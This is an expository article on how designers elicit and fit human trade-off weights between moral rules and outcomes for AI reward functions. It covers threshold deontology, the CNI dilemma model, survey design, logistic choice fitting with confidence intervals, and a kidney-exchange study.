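# Eliciting Human Trade-Off Weights Between Moral Rules and Outcomes for AI Objectives

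## What a trade-off weight is and why people are asked for it

A trade-off weight is a number that fixes how much better an outcome has to be before it justifies breaking a moral rule. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether such numbers exist, but engineers need them because much AI software scores each possible action and takes the one with the highest score. If good results and broken rules both affect that score, someone has to decide how much each counts. One proposal is to show people cases in which a rule and a good outcome conflict, and work out the weights from their answers. Researchers call this elicitation. It comes from decision analysis, the study of choices with several competing aims. *Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs* (Keeney, 2002) defines a value trade-off as how much one must gain on one objective to make up for a loss on another.

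Much of the AI work on the problem uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward and learns to favor actions that bring more reward. *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics* (2024), a systematic review, found that many researchers write the ethics into that reward. Some add an ethical reward to the ordinary ones for profit or efficiency. Others treat ethics as a constraint, sometimes with a penalty for breaching it.

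### The blended objective

The simplest way to put outcomes and rules into one score is a subtraction:

score(a) = S(a) − Σ w_i v_i(a)

Here a is an action and S(a) rates how good its result is. In some systems S is instead a learned moral score, the output of a model that researchers trained on human judgments of how good or acceptable actions are. The term v_i(a) counts how many times the action violates rule i, and the rule weight w_i is the penalty for each violation. The software subtracts the total penalty from S(a) and chooses the action with the highest value. The whole expression is called a blended objective.

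Training an agent only on outcomes or only on rules works poorly. *RLVP* (2026) adds a penalty for breaking rules to a reward for finishing a task. It reports that agents trained on the reward alone solved the task but often broke rules. With the penalty alone, task success fell to zero in every run, because an agent can avoid the penalty by doing nothing.

Suppose a user tells an AI assistant something in confidence, and the assistant could prevent harm to a third person by passing it on. The outcome score S is 7 if the assistant discloses and 3 if it stays silent. Disclosing breaks one rule once, so its total score is 7 − w, compared with 3 for silence. The assistant therefore discloses if the weight w is below 4 and stays silent if w is above 4. If w is exactly 4, the options tie, so an outcome gain of 4 is the indifference point for that weight. People also have indifference points, where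 the gain makes them equally ready to keep the rule or break it. Elicitation tries to choose w so that the formula's indifference point matches the person's.

Multiplying every outcome score by ten gives disclosure 70 and silence 30 without changing anything in the case. A weight of 5, which was enough to protect the confidence before, now leaves disclosure ahead by 65 to 30, and restoring the old behaviour would take a weight of 50. "A weight of 5" therefore means nothing until someone states what one unit of S is and what counts as one violation. The weight is then an exchange rate. If S counts lives saved, a weight of 3 means three lives per violation.

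This rules out the most obvious survey question, which asks people to rate a rule's importance from 1 to 10. Standard decision analysis scales each attribute from the worst available outcome to the best, so an attribute's weight should grow when that range grows. *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* tested this in two experiments and found that weights from direct importance ratings did not change with the range. Even sincere importance ratings are therefore unsuitable as values of w.

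The formula makes two further assumptions. First, violations add up, so enough small ones outweigh a grave one, as *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026), a thesis on training software to follow norms, points out. If a white lie has a penalty of 0.1 and a betrayal has a penalty of 4, forty-one white lies are worse than the betrayal. Second, the penalty scales with probability, so software that maximises its expected score treats a one-in-ten chance of a violation as a tenth of a violation. Moral philosophers have only recently begun to ask how someone who believes in strict rules should handle such risks.

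### Absolute rules, thresholds and costs

A rule that enough benefit can outweigh is only one conception of a moral rule. Deontological theories hold that some acts are wrong even when they would bring about a better result, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* describes two plausible ways for such theories to deal with catastrophe. Its stock example asks whether one may torture an innocent person to save ten, a thousand or a million others from a hidden nuclear device. An absolutist forbids the torture whatever the number. A threshold deontologist holds that the rule applies up to some point, after which consequences decide, so one may not torture to save two people but may do so to save a thousand. The threshold is the same for every rule in the simple version of this view, but rises with the gravity of the wrong in the sliding-scale version, so that it takes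 less to justify stepping on a snail than stepping on a baby.

A finite weight treats breaking a rule as a loss that a good enough outcome can outweigh. It can work as an absolute ban only if there is a limit on how much breaking the rule can improve the outcome. If S runs from 0 to 10 and a permitted action is always available, any weight above 10 works as a ban. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) proves a similar result for policies, which are complete plans of what to do in each situation. It shows that if at least one ethical policy exists, some finite weight makes every score-maximising policy ethical. The Pinocchio thesis advises against penalties because, when reward has no upper bound, some reward may always be large enough to outweigh the penalty. This is compatible with the 2022 result, which requires a limit on the gain from a violation.

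The Pinocchio thesis ranks the considerations instead of weighing them. Its agent first discards every action that does not minimise expected violations, then compares the rewards of those that remain. In one example, an autonomous taxi can stop illegally in the road for a customer, for a reward of 100, or drive on at the speed limit to a parking spot, for a reward of 60. The ranking agent drives on, whatever the rewards are. An agent that subtracts a weighted penalty for the violation would stop in the road at any weight below 40.

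Thresholds are a closer match. With one rule, one possible violation and one permitted alternative, a threshold of 4 and a weight of 4 produce the same choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that sliding-scale threshold deontology may pick out exactly the same acts as a form of consequentialism that gives extra weight to the agent's own wrongdoing. But the choices can differ when there are more options. Suppose silence is worth 3, telling one person 8, and telling two people 9, with each telling a separate breach. At a weight of 4 the scores are 3, 4 and 1, so the assistant tells one person. With a threshold of 4, both disclosures are permitted because each improves on silence by more than 4, and if only consequences matter beyond the threshold, the assistant should tell two people. Threshold theorists have not settled how to reason past the threshold, so a designer who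 uses a weighted sum implicitly takes a position on that question.

Weights also face the standard objection to thresholds: nobody can say why the threshold should be a thousand lives rather than nine hundred or two thousand. In *Deontology, Thresholds, and Efficiency*, Wonnell (2011) questions whether mathematical threshold functions are the right way to think about the limits of deontology, given that moral judgments jump discontinuously and that following a rule is supposed to feel different from doing a sum.

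No weight can express some fairly ordinary tolerances, such as a limit on violations per episode. *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions* (Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley, 2026) compares two ways of training agents in a survival game where killing harmless animals is an easy way to get food. Some agents maximised a weighted sum of game reward and a penalty of 10 per kill, at five different weights. Others earned credit for game reward only while they stayed within a budget of one kill per episode (one play of the game). When the researchers compared agents with similar average game scores (35.3 for the weighted agent, 34.2 for the budget agent), the weighted agent exceeded one kill in 13.8% of episodes and the budget agent in 0.4%. Heavier weights reduced killing but also lowered game scores, and on averages alone the methods were indistinguishable.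 The study used one game and three training runs per setting, so the exact percentages deserve little trust. However, the gap has a mathematical cause, since a linear sum counts two kills in one episode the same as one kill in each of two episodes.

### Setting the weights by hand

Designers can choose weights without asking anyone. Mbrice, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *The Ethical Decision Head*, describe a component for autonomous cars that takes over when braking can no longer prevent a collision, and either holds the course or swerves left or right. Its reward has three terms:

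R_total = 0.3 R_base + 0.7 R_learned + λ R_explicit

R_base encodes safety constraints, and R_learned comes from a model trained on people's comparisons of driving decisions. The third term, which λ switches on or off, is off by default. One version of this term subtracts 100 whenever the car swerves and injures a pedestrian.

Mbrice and colleagues explain that the penalty of 100 is large relative to any positive reward the car could achieve, so the trained policy should never choose such a swerve. They clip the learned reward to between −3 and 3, so the learned term can shift the total by at most 4.2 from one extreme to the other. The 100 doesn't measure how wrong the swerve is, since 1,000 would work equally well and the penalty is the same for one injured pedestrian as for five. The weights of 0.3 on the base term and 0.7 on the learned reward do make trade-offs, but these are hard to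 interpret. Mbrice and colleagues want human preferences to dominate and the base term to steady early training, which explains why 0.7 is the larger weight but not why it is exactly 0.7. They also rescale the learned reward by its standard deviation before weighting it, so the 0.7 applies to standard deviations of model outputs, which can't be converted into injuries or lives without further work.

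Tummala and Inclezan (2025), in *Autonomous Agents and Policy Compliance*, ran into trouble with an even simpler scale. Their planner for a self-driving car assigns 1 to 3 penalty points per violation, though they offer these figures as an illustration and would leave the real ones to experts in ethics and traffic regulation. On that scale, failing to stop for pedestrians who are crossing carries the same 3-point penalty as exceeding the speed limit by 20 mph. They therefore raise the penalty to 50 for rules that protect pedestrians and children near school buses, then add a hard constraint against any plan that incurs it. With that constraint in place, the 50 no longer works as a weight and only marks the rules that the car may not break.

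An algorithm can also compute the weights. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) describes "ethical embedding", in which an algorithm finds weights that guarantee ethically optimal behaviour while interfering as little as possible with the agent's learning. This is a sensible way to enforce a rule that someone has already chosen. But the computed weight depends on how much reward the agent can gain by breaking the rule in a particular environment. If that reward doubles, the required weight rises, even though the violation is no worse.

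To check how badly hand-set weights can go wrong, *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) works out the indifference points that published reward functions imply. It compares a completed trip, a car that stays parked, and a trip that ends in a crash halfway. Suppose a reward function gives these 1, 0 and −9. Driving with a success probability p is then worth p − 9(1 − p), which equals the value of staying parked when p is 0.9. This function therefore scores driving above staying parked as long as the car crashes on fewer than one trip in ten.

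Of the nine reward functions from the research literature that allowed this analysis, seven ranked the crash above staying parked. Even the strictest would have accepted a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as a legally drunk 16- to 17-year-old American, by Knox and colleagues' rough estimate of that group's collision rate. One of the nine was for a racing game, where real-world safety doesn't matter. If a designer worries that a heavy crash penalty will teach a beginner policy never to move, Knox and colleagues answer that the penalty can start light and rise to its true value as the driving improves. All eight teams that described their design process to them had adjusted their reward functions by trial and error until the trained car behaved satisfactorily. The reward functions were for research systems, not cars on sale, but they had passed peer review without anyone noticing these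 implications.

### The case for asking people, and three tests

A hand-set weight implies an exchange rate whether or not its designer works it out. The strongest reason to elicit weights from people is that it makes this rate explicit and lets designers check it against people's judgments. Knox and colleagues propose comparing a reward function's indifference points with those of the people who have a stake in the driving. Mbrice and colleagues add that a hand-written reward such as "minimize casualties" is easy to write but omits the implicit duties and sensitivity to context in human moral judgment. Elicitation can also capture disagreement between people. In *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) observe that values are notoriously hard to engineer into software and that people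 weigh them differently, so they try to learn each agent's weights from its choices and behaviour. However, they model a value system as a weighted linear sum from the outset. A procedure like theirs will return weights even for people who do not think in sums, and some people refuse to trade one value against another at all.

Asking people does not guarantee good numbers. Keeney lists twelve important mistakes that people frequently make when they state trade-offs. Even a faultless survey would show only what respondents would do, for example that the typical respondent would break a confidence to save three lives but not two. Surveying more people would not settle whether an AI system should act on that threshold.

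The Ethical Decision Head is a small example of the gap between human values and normative theory, which Mbrice and colleagues warn against treating as the same thing. Its designers wanted a utilitarian car, one that minimises casualties, but their human raters tended to reward self-sacrifice instead. Those ratings spoiled the training signal if the aim was to implement utilitarianism, but were the signal needed if the aim was a car that reflects human judgment. Even then, there were only two raters, both from a college population. Further training could not have settled whether to prefer the theory or the raters' judgment.

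An elicited weight therefore has to pass three tests before it can be considered better than a designer's guess. The first is stability, which means that a person asked the same question on another day should have roughly the same indifference point. If someone's weight for confidences is 5 on Monday and 3 on Friday, whether the assistant in the example keeps the confidence will depend on the day of the survey.

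The second test is independence of context. Software that uses a weight estimated from questions about medical secrets will also handle business secrets and family quarrels. With the units held fixed, the weight should predict people's judgments in those cases too, or the designers should at least know where it doesn't.

The third test is legitimacy, or whether the weight has enough authority to govern a system that affects people who never answered the survey. For cars alone, Knox and colleagues count passengers, manufacturers, regulators, cyclists, pedestrians and nearby residents among those with a stake. Experiments can settle the first two tests, but legitimacy depends on who took part, what they understood their answers would be used for, and what reason everyone else has to accept the result.

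## Writing questions that separate the rule from the outcome

In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto another track, where it will kill one. Psychologists have used it more than any other case to study conflicts between moral rules and outcomes. A researcher could try to derive a rule weight from it by varying the number of people saved and noting where respondents start to accept the killing. A rule weight should reflect only respect for the rule against killing, but respondents may also refuse to divert the trolley because they care little whether one person dies or five, or because they prefer doing nothing whatever the situation.

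Acceptance is just as ambiguous. People with strong psychopathic traits accept such sacrifices more often than other people do, but this seems to be mainly because the rule matters less to them, not because they care more about saving lives. Gawronski and Ng (2024), in *Beyond Trolleyology*, pooled studies that measure sensitivity to norms and to consequences separately. Psychopathy correlated at −0.45 with sensitivity to norms and −0.15 with sensitivity to consequences.

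### The CNI model

*Consequences, norms, and generalized inaction in moral dilemmas* (Gawronski, Armstrong and colleagues, 2017) introduced the CNI model (for consequences, norms and inaction), which provides the separate measures. Each dilemma has four versions, because a norm either forbids or requires the action, and acting does either more good than harm or more harm than good.

In one dilemma, the respondent directs a hospital in a developing country, where a foreign student has caught a rare and contagious virus. In the versions where the moral rule forbids acting, the respondent decides whether to give her the only drug that stops the virus from spreading, which would kill her because of an immune deficiency. In the versions where the rule requires acting, she will die unless she goes home for treatment, and the respondent decides whether to take her out of quarantine and risk an outbreak.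 The virus either is deadly to seniors and children or causes severe stomach cramps, which changes whether acting does more good than harm.

The model treats each answer as the result of up to three chance steps. With probability C, the respondent decides by the consequences, acting only if this would do more good than harm. Otherwise, with probability N, the respondent follows the norm, doing what it requires or refraining from what it forbids. If the respondent uses neither the consequences nor the norm, they do nothing with probability I and act with probability 1 − I. An I of 0.5 means they have no general leaning toward acting or not acting.

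Let b = (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I), the probability of acting when neither consequences nor norms settle the matter. If C = 0.3, N = 0.4 and I = 0.5, then b = 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.21. The norm settles the answer with probability (1 − C)N = 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28. The four versions then give these results:

| Version | Probability of acting | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Norm forbids, benefits greater | C + b | 0.30 + 0.21 = 0.51 |
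| Norm forbids, benefits smaller | b | 0.21 |
| Norm requires, benefits greater | C + (1 − C)N + b | 0.30 + 0.28 + 0.21 = 0.79 |
| Norm requires, benefits smaller | (1 − C)N + b | 0.28 + 0.21 = 0.49 |

A trolley question supplies only the top row, and many combinations of values produce 0.51. For example, someone with C = 0.51 and N = 1 always follows either the consequences or the norm, while someone with C = 0, N = 0 and I = 0.49 ignores both and acts slightly more often than not. All four versions together determine the parameters. The probability of acting is 0.30 higher when the benefits are greater, so C = 0.30. It is 0.28 higher when the norm requires action than when the norm forbids it, and dividing 0.28 by 1 − C gives N = 0.4. The value of I then follows from b. The four equations have only three unknowns, so they also allow one check on the model, which requires the effect of consequences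 to be the same under both kinds of norm.

The distinction also matters when language models do the judging. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues, 2025) found that models, like people, accepted sacrifices more readily after discussing them in groups. Groups of people shift because they become more sensitive to consequences, but the groups of models became either less sensitive to norms or more impartial between strangers and familiar people.

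N is still a probability, not a rule weight. It can't be converted into an exchange rate because the virus dilemma never gives the number of seniors and children at risk. N also depends on the order of the model's steps. If the model applied the norm before the consequences, the same four probabilities in the table would give C = 0.42 and N = 0.28, and consequences would now appear to matter more than norms. *On the validity of the CNI model of moral decision-making* (Gawronski, Conway and colleagues, 2020), a reply to critics, found the same reversal in real data when it reanalysed the 2017 experiments with the order switched. One group of respondents went from C = 0.21 and N = 0.25 to C = 0.26 and N = 0.20. In 21 of 24 comparisons between groups, the order did not change whether the difference was statistically significant. The order therefore matters little when testing whether women are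 more sensitive to norms than men, but it can change whether norms appear to count for more than consequences.

The CAN algorithm, an alternative that Gawronski and Ng describe, avoids the problem by using the plain differences between action rates, here 0.30 for consequences and 0.28 for norms. But both methods average over very different rules, so a designer who needs a penalty for torture would learn little from the result. In the first of the 2017 experiments, changing the norm from forbidding action to requiring it raised the rate of action by about 49 percentage points in a dilemma about organ transplants and by 15 points in one about torture. Changing the consequences changed the rate by 8 points for transplants and 37 for torture.

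### Which rule did the respondent see?

*Consequences, norms, and inaction* (Baron and Goodwin, 2020) rejects the CNI model, partly because a bias against action may explain why people follow rules such as the one against killing, and so should not count as a separate influence. Gawronski and colleagues accept that general inaction can express a norm, "first, do no harm", but maintain that following both norms that forbid action and norms that require it is a different pattern. Removing all preference for inaction from the data could therefore remove part of the rule being weighed. A designer has to decide beforehand whether to penalize only causing a death or also allowing one.

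Baron and Goodwin also asked participants which response in a dilemma, if any, a rule favoured. Many gave answers that conflicted with the norms the dilemma was supposed to contain. Gawronski and colleagues replied that the model describes patterns in behaviour, not what people consciously think. The model fitted the data in 21 of 23 published studies by Gawronski's group, and N was above zero in all of them, except in a subgroup with high psychopathy scores. Gawronski and colleagues did drop a kidnapping dilemma because changing the norm had no reliable effect on answers in six of eight studies and the wrong effect in the other two.

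This is a reasonable defence of the model as psychology, but it doesn't help someone who wants to attach a penalty to a particular rule. If respondents refuse to give the drug because they think doctors owe patients honesty, their answers don't measure the penalty for killing. Baron and Goodwin's question about which rule applies is an easy way to detect this, and any survey of rule weights should include it.

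The dispute about "perverse" answers is harder to settle. Baron and Goodwin call answers perverse when they go against both the norm and the consequences, such as acting when the action is forbidden and does more harm than good. In the worked example, 21% of answers to that version are perverse, as are the 21% that refuse an action the norm requires and the consequences favour. Gawronski and Ng acknowledge that the model cannot estimate I reliably without such answers. In a 2021 rejoinder, Baron and Goodwin argued that perverse answers arise because the dilemmas are ambiguous, so a trait like psychopathy may change how people read a dilemma rather than how much they care about norms. Researchers can test this by rewriting the dilemmas until readers agree on the rule and on which result is worse, then checking whether the perverse answers disappear. They should also include attention checks,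 since careless readers give the same answers.

### Wording, actors and answer options

"Is it acceptable to do this?" and "Would you do this?" measure different things. In the studies that Gawronski and Ng pooled, people who said what they would do were less sensitive to norms and more inclined to inaction than people who judged what was acceptable, but the two groups did not differ in sensitivity to consequences. In one experiment, N (sensitivity to norms) was 0.39 for acceptability and 0.33 for action, while I (preference for inaction) was 0.48 and 0.61. A trolley question would not have revealed these differences, because lower sensitivity to norms makes people more willing to act and a stronger preference for inaction makes them less willing. With that experiment's estimates, the formula gives about 45% acting under both wordings.

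A weight fitted to "Would you?" answers may therefore include a reluctance to get personally involved, and there is no obvious reason to build that reluctance into software. The acceptability question can fail to locate an indifference point, because someone can find both options acceptable. It is better to ask which option is morally better, and to give a random part of the sample the other wordings to see how much the results change. Researchers should also be careful about asking people to justify their answers, since *Thinking About Reasons for One's Choices Increases Sensitivity to Moral Norms* found that considering reasons changes people's judgments.

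Most dilemmas describe a human actor or address the respondent as "you", but the weight will govern a machine. Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025), in *Robots in the moral loop*, summarise earlier research in which people blamed humans more for harmful action and robots more for harmful inaction. If judgments of what is right follow the same pattern, a survey about human actors will make the machine's penalty for harmful actions too high. Researchers can test this directly by randomly giving half the sample a case with a human actor and the other half the same case with an AI system, then comparing the indifference points. The actor's apparent motives also need to stay fixed. In an Australian study that Gawronski and Ng review, respondents showed a stronger general preference for inaction when the actor had selfish intentions. Some people may assume selfish intentions behind a company's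 AI system.

Uncertain outcomes can inflate the measured weight of a rule. In four experiments, also in the review, people were less sensitive to consequences when an outcome was described as something that "might" happen instead of something that "will" happen, but their sensitivity to norms did not reliably change. Suppose a respondent would break a confidence for any expected gain above 4. If they read that disclosure might produce a gain of 8, and take "might" to mean a 50% chance, they expect a gain of 4 and are indifferent. A researcher who treats the gain as certain will record a weight of 8 instead of 4. Writing "will" only partly solves this, because respondents may not believe it. Researchers can state several probabilities, ask people afterwards how likely they thought the outcome was, and check whether the weight stays the same when the gain is multiplied by that probability.

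A forced choice makes undecided people pick an option, and if they tend to pick inaction, their indecision will look like respect for the rule. Letting them skip causes a different error. In a version of the CNI task with a skip option, 74.0% of the skipped questions were ones where the norm and the consequences conflicted. Only those questions show how people weigh one against the other, so discarding the skips leaves the answers of people who found the trade-off easy. Some people skip because they are close to indifference, while others refuse to compare a rule with an outcome at all. To tell them apart, the survey can ask again with a somewhat larger benefit. People close to indifference should then break the rule, and people who refuse the comparison should skip again. The skip option may also affect the other answers. In that task, norms that require an action had more influence than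 norms that forbid one, contrary to most earlier evidence, and Gawronski and Ng suspect that the skip option caused this. Giving the option to only half the sample would test their explanation.

Some surveys let people treat both sides equally or choose a compromise, and many do. In Tossell and colleagues' study of 62 military cadets, 61% of initial choices were intermediate ones. Rating each option on a scale also lets people express mild views, but an acceptability rating of 6 out of 7 doesn't correspond to an amount of outcome, and two people may use the same scale differently. At a minimum, the option each respondent rates higher should be the one they pick in a direct comparison.

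The range of stakes limits which thresholds a survey can find. If the smallest benefit is five lives, respondents who would break the rule for two lives and those who need four give identical answers. If the largest benefit is ten lives, someone with a threshold of a thousand looks like an absolutist. Gawronski and colleagues also doubt that diverting the trolley is a utilitarian answer if the person would do it whether it saved five lives or only one. The stakes should therefore run from benefits for which almost nobody would break the rule to benefits so large that raising them further changes no one's answer. Respondents may also take the range as a hint and put their threshold near its middle. If groups that see different ranges have different indifference points in the same units, the range has partly determined the weight that the survey was supposed to measure.

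### Separating what people want from what they predict

Answers to even a carefully worded question can mix values with forecasts. Many people support confidentiality because they expect that patients will stop confiding in doctors who break it. If the outcome score S already includes this effect, a penalty fitted to these people's answers counts it again.

Suppose an assistant can prevent harm by disclosing a secret, and disclosure scores 9 on its immediate results. The designer subtracts 2 for lost trust, so S is 7, compared with 3 for silence. A respondent who sees only the immediate results would disclose for any gain above 5, of which 2 is for the lost trust and 3 is for the breach itself. The immediate gain is 9 − 3 = 6, so the respondent favours disclosure. If the designer uses the full 5 as the rule weight, they count the lost trust twice, and the assistant stays silent because disclosure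 scores only 7 − 5 = 2. With the correct weight of 3, disclosure scores 7 − 3 = 4 and the assistant discloses.

Konya, Ovadya and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Alignment*, call this mixture normative-empirical conflation. They model a person's support for an action by multiplying how much the person wants each possible future by how much they think the action changes its probability, then adding up the results. Two people who want the same future can therefore disagree about the action because one of them predicts badly. In their example, a member of the public rates chatbot replies to someone in a health crisis. She wants the reply most likely to keep that person alive, but lacks the medical knowledge to recognise it.

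Their solution is to ask the public for objectives and have experts write the rules most likely to achieve them. They tried it on chatbot conversations about mental health, divided into informational, non-urgent and high-risk queries. About 300 Americans proposed good outcomes to pursue, bad outcomes to avoid, and values, such as compassion, that should constrain how a chatbot does this. GPT-4 condensed the statements with the broadest support, seven mental health experts revised them, and about 300 members of the public voted on the results. They kept an objective if more than 75% of voters supported it overall and more than 66% supported it in every demographic group.

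Public support for the final sets of objectives was 96% to 98%, against 76% for a mental health policy from an earlier version of the process. Konya and colleagues suspect that separating values from predictions explains the difference, but they did not test this. An objective such as compassion is also vaguer than a policy, which makes it easier to support. In the sample, 19% of people were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 52% in a national survey.

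The experts then produced 9 to 27 rules for each kind of query and judged whether each rule would help or hurt each objective. A rule's weight was the share of experts who expected it to help minus the share who expected it to hurt, averaged over the objectives. A language model graded how well chatbot replies followed the rules, and each reply's score was the weighted average of these grades. On 65 replies, the scores correlated at 0.84 with the experts' ratings of how well the replies served the objectives. The AUC for separating good from bad replies was 0.964, which means that a randomly chosen good reply would score above a randomly chosen bad one about 96% of the time.

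These weights are forecasts of how much each rule helps, not measures of how wrong it is to break it, so using them as penalties beside an outcome score would repeat the double counting. They also made almost no difference, since giving every rule the same weight lowered the correlation only from 0.84 to 0.83. A more useful result for elicitation is that the experts' personal support for each rule, which they gave before considering the objectives, was a poor guide to how useful the rule was for recognising good replies (a slightly negative correlation of −0.17).

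The separation in *Chain of Alignment* is incomplete, because one objective is that the user feels reassured "leading to increased confidence and hopefulness", which contains a prediction about what reassurance does. The process also selects objectives that nearly everyone supports, without measuring how much of one people would give up for another. But a survey of rule weights could use the same division of labour. Experts would forecast the results of keeping and breaking the rule, including long-term effects such as lost trust, and respondents would say which option is better given that forecast. A follow-up question would ask what they actually expected to happen. If respondents who doubt the forecast require larger gains to break the rule than those who accept the forecast, part of the apparent rule weight is probably a disagreement about the facts.

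## Fitting weights to pairwise comparisons

A survey about breaking a rule can measure what percentage of people would break it to save one life and what percentage would break it to save three. Converting these percentages into a weight for the rule requires a model of how people choose between two options. Researchers usually use the logistic choice model, which also underlies many methods for training AI systems on human comparisons.

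### The logistic choice model

The model gives each option a score V, a weighted sum of the option's features. When someone can break a rule to save lives, the score is

V = b × lives saved − c × violations

where b is the weight of one life and c is the weight of one violation. If everyone shared these weights and always picked the higher score, every question would get a unanimous answer. Real surveys don't look like that, so the model adds a random error to each score to cover inattention, mood and anything the features leave out. It assumes that the errors are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer tail on one side. The difference between two such errors follows a logistic curve, which gives the probability of choosing option A over option B:

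P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(V_A − V_B))

Options with equal scores each get 50% of the choices. A lead of 1 raises an option's share to 73%, and a lead of 2 raises it to 88%.

The Bradley-Terry model, which ranks contestants by who beats whom, is a version of the same formula. It gives each contestant i a positive score p_i and sets the probability that i beats j at p_i / (p_i + p_j). Substituting p = e^V turns this into the logistic formula. Plain Bradley-Terry estimates a separate score for every contestant. A version with features computes each score from the contestant's features and a few weights, so it can also make predictions about cases that the survey left out.

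The weights are easier to fit if we rewrite the formula in log-odds, the logarithm of P / (1 − P), because the log-odds of choosing A are V_A − V_B. Suppose a survey asks people whether to break a rule once to save n extra lives. The log-odds of breaking the rule are then bn − c.

| Extra lives saved | Share who break the rule | Log-odds | Equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | ln(0.27/0.73) = −0.99 | b − c = −0.99 |
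| 3 | 50% | ln(0.50/0.50) = 0 | 3b − c = 0 |
| 5 | 73% | ln(0.73/0.27) = 0.99 | 5b − c = 0.99 |

Subtracting the first equation from the last gives 4b = 1.98, so b is about 0.5 per life. The middle equation then gives c = 3b, or about 1.5 per violation. The exchange rate, c/b, is three lives per violation. Real percentages rarely fall on a straight line, so software computes the b and c that make the observed answers most probable, a method called maximum likelihood. Here the method would return the same values, because the line passes through all three points.

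The rule weight of 1.5 is correct in a blended objective only if the outcome score counts each life as 0.5. If it counts each life as 1, the rule weight is 3. The sizes of the fitted weights also depend on how much people's answers vary. A group that split 12%, 50% and 88% on the same questions would have weights of about 1 per life and 3 for the rule, which are twice as large but give the same exchange rate.

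The fitted model also predicts, implausibly, that only 62% of people would save one life when doing so breaks no rule, since the log-odds of saving it are 0.5. This is probably because the invented respondents disagree about the rule rather than choosing at random. The survey would show exactly the same percentages if each respondent had a fixed minimum number of lives for which they would break the rule, and that minimum were one for 27% of them, two or three for another 23%, four or five for another 23%, and higher for the rest. Distinguishing disagreement from random choice requires several answers from each person and a model whose weights can differ between people.

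Every question in the table involves exactly one violation, so c includes the effect of anything else that separates breaking the rule from keeping it, such as the general reluctance to act that the CNI model measures. Questions where acting breaks no rule would also let researchers estimate that reluctance and remove it from c.

### An interval for the exchange rate

Suppose 100 different people answered each question. The standard errors are then 0.08 for b and 0.27 for c, which gives 95% intervals of 0.34 to 0.65 and 0.96 to 2.02. The errors in b and c have a correlation of 0.89, so a sample that overstates one will usually overstate the other, and the ratio c/b varies much less than either weight. Dividing the extremes of the two intervals therefore gives a range for the ratio, 1.5 to 5.9 lives, that is far too wide.

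The delta method takes this into account. With r for the ratio c/b, the approximate variance is

Var(r) = [Var(c) − 2r Cov(b, c) + r² Var(b)] / b²

For the invented data, the bracket is 0.0726 − 0.1142 + 0.0571 = 0.0155. Dividing by b² gives 0.063, so the standard error is 0.25 and the 95% interval runs from 2.5 to 3.5 lives.

The approximation gets worse in small samples. If only 22 people answer each question, and 6, 11 and 16 of them break the rule, the percentages and the exchange rate hardly change, but the delta method's interval becomes 1.9 to 4.1 lives. Fieller's method, which keeps every value of r for which c − rb does not differ significantly from zero, gives 1.6 to 4.4. It is safer because its interval is unbounded when the data cannot rule out b = 0, meaning that people's answers may not depend on the number of lives at all. The data then do not establish an exchange rate, but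 the delta method would still give a finite interval.

Both calculations assume independent answers. When each person answers several questions, researchers can use a bootstrap instead. They draw people at random from the sample, with replacement, and refit the model to all of those people's answers. They repeat this a few thousand times and take the middle 95% of the resulting ratios as the interval. None of these methods accounts for errors from a badly worded question.

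A survey can also ask for the exchange rate directly. *Social Choice for Moral AI* gives an example from Conitzer in which people state how many gallons of gasoline are as bad to use as one bag of landfill trash is to produce. Conitzer recommends comparing such answers by their logarithms, because the step from 1 to 2 resembles the step from 1,000 to 2,000 more than the step from 1,000 to 1,001. Logarithms also give the same result whether people state gallons per bag or bags per gallon. For the same reason, it makes sense to compute the interval for a fitted exchange rate on a log scale and then convert it back. With 100 people per question, this again gives about 2.5 to 3.5 lives.

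### Who should get the kidney?

In a kidney exchange, patients whose willing donors are medically incompatible with them swap donors. Software chooses the swaps, and often several sets of swaps produce the same number of transplants. For example, two patients may both need the one available donor, so one has to wait. In most exchanges, a committee decides which patients get priority, often ad hoc. *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues, 2020) presents an early full pipeline that learns these priorities from the public.

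Freedman and colleagues first asked 100 people to name four attributes that an allocation policy morally ought to consider and four that it ought not to. Age got 80 votes for and 10 against, although the question had mentioned age as an example. Health-related behaviour got 53 for and 5 against, and general health 44 for and 9 against. Whether the patient had dependents came fourth, with 18 for and 5 against, so they kept the top three. They gave each attribute two values: 30 or 70 years old, one drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and skin cancer in remission or no other major health problem. This made eight patient profiles. A new group of 289 people then each chose between the two profiles in all 28 possible pairs, for 8,092 choices in total.

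A Bradley-Terry fit gave the 30-year-old healthy light drinker a score of 1. The same patient with skin cancer scored 0.236, the healthy heavy drinker of the same age scored 0.103, and the 70-year-old heavy drinker with cancer scored lowest, at 0.003. The top two scores mean that about 81% of people would choose the first patient over the second, since 1 / (1 + 0.236) = 0.81. Nearly everyone can make the same choice even when it hardly matters to them, so this percentage doesn't measure how much people care about the choice. Freedman and colleagues warn that saving the first patient isn't four times as important as saving the second, even though the first score is more than four times as high.

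A second fit computed the scores from the three attributes, with one weight for each. The published table prints these scores beside the wrong profiles, but matched to the right ones, they imply that being 70 lowers V by 2.4, heavy drinking by 2.0 and cancer by 1.2. A single weight per attribute is only roughly right. In the separately fitted scores, cancer lowers V by 1.4 for a young light drinker and 1.1 for an old one, so its weight depends on age even within one short survey.

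These weights can't be converted into numbers of lives, because respondents were never asked to choose between, say, two patients of one kind and three of another. Freedman and colleagues therefore judged it inappropriate to let the weights affect the number of transplants. Their algorithm first finds the largest possible number of transplants, then picks, from the sets of swaps that reach this number, the one with the highest total weight.

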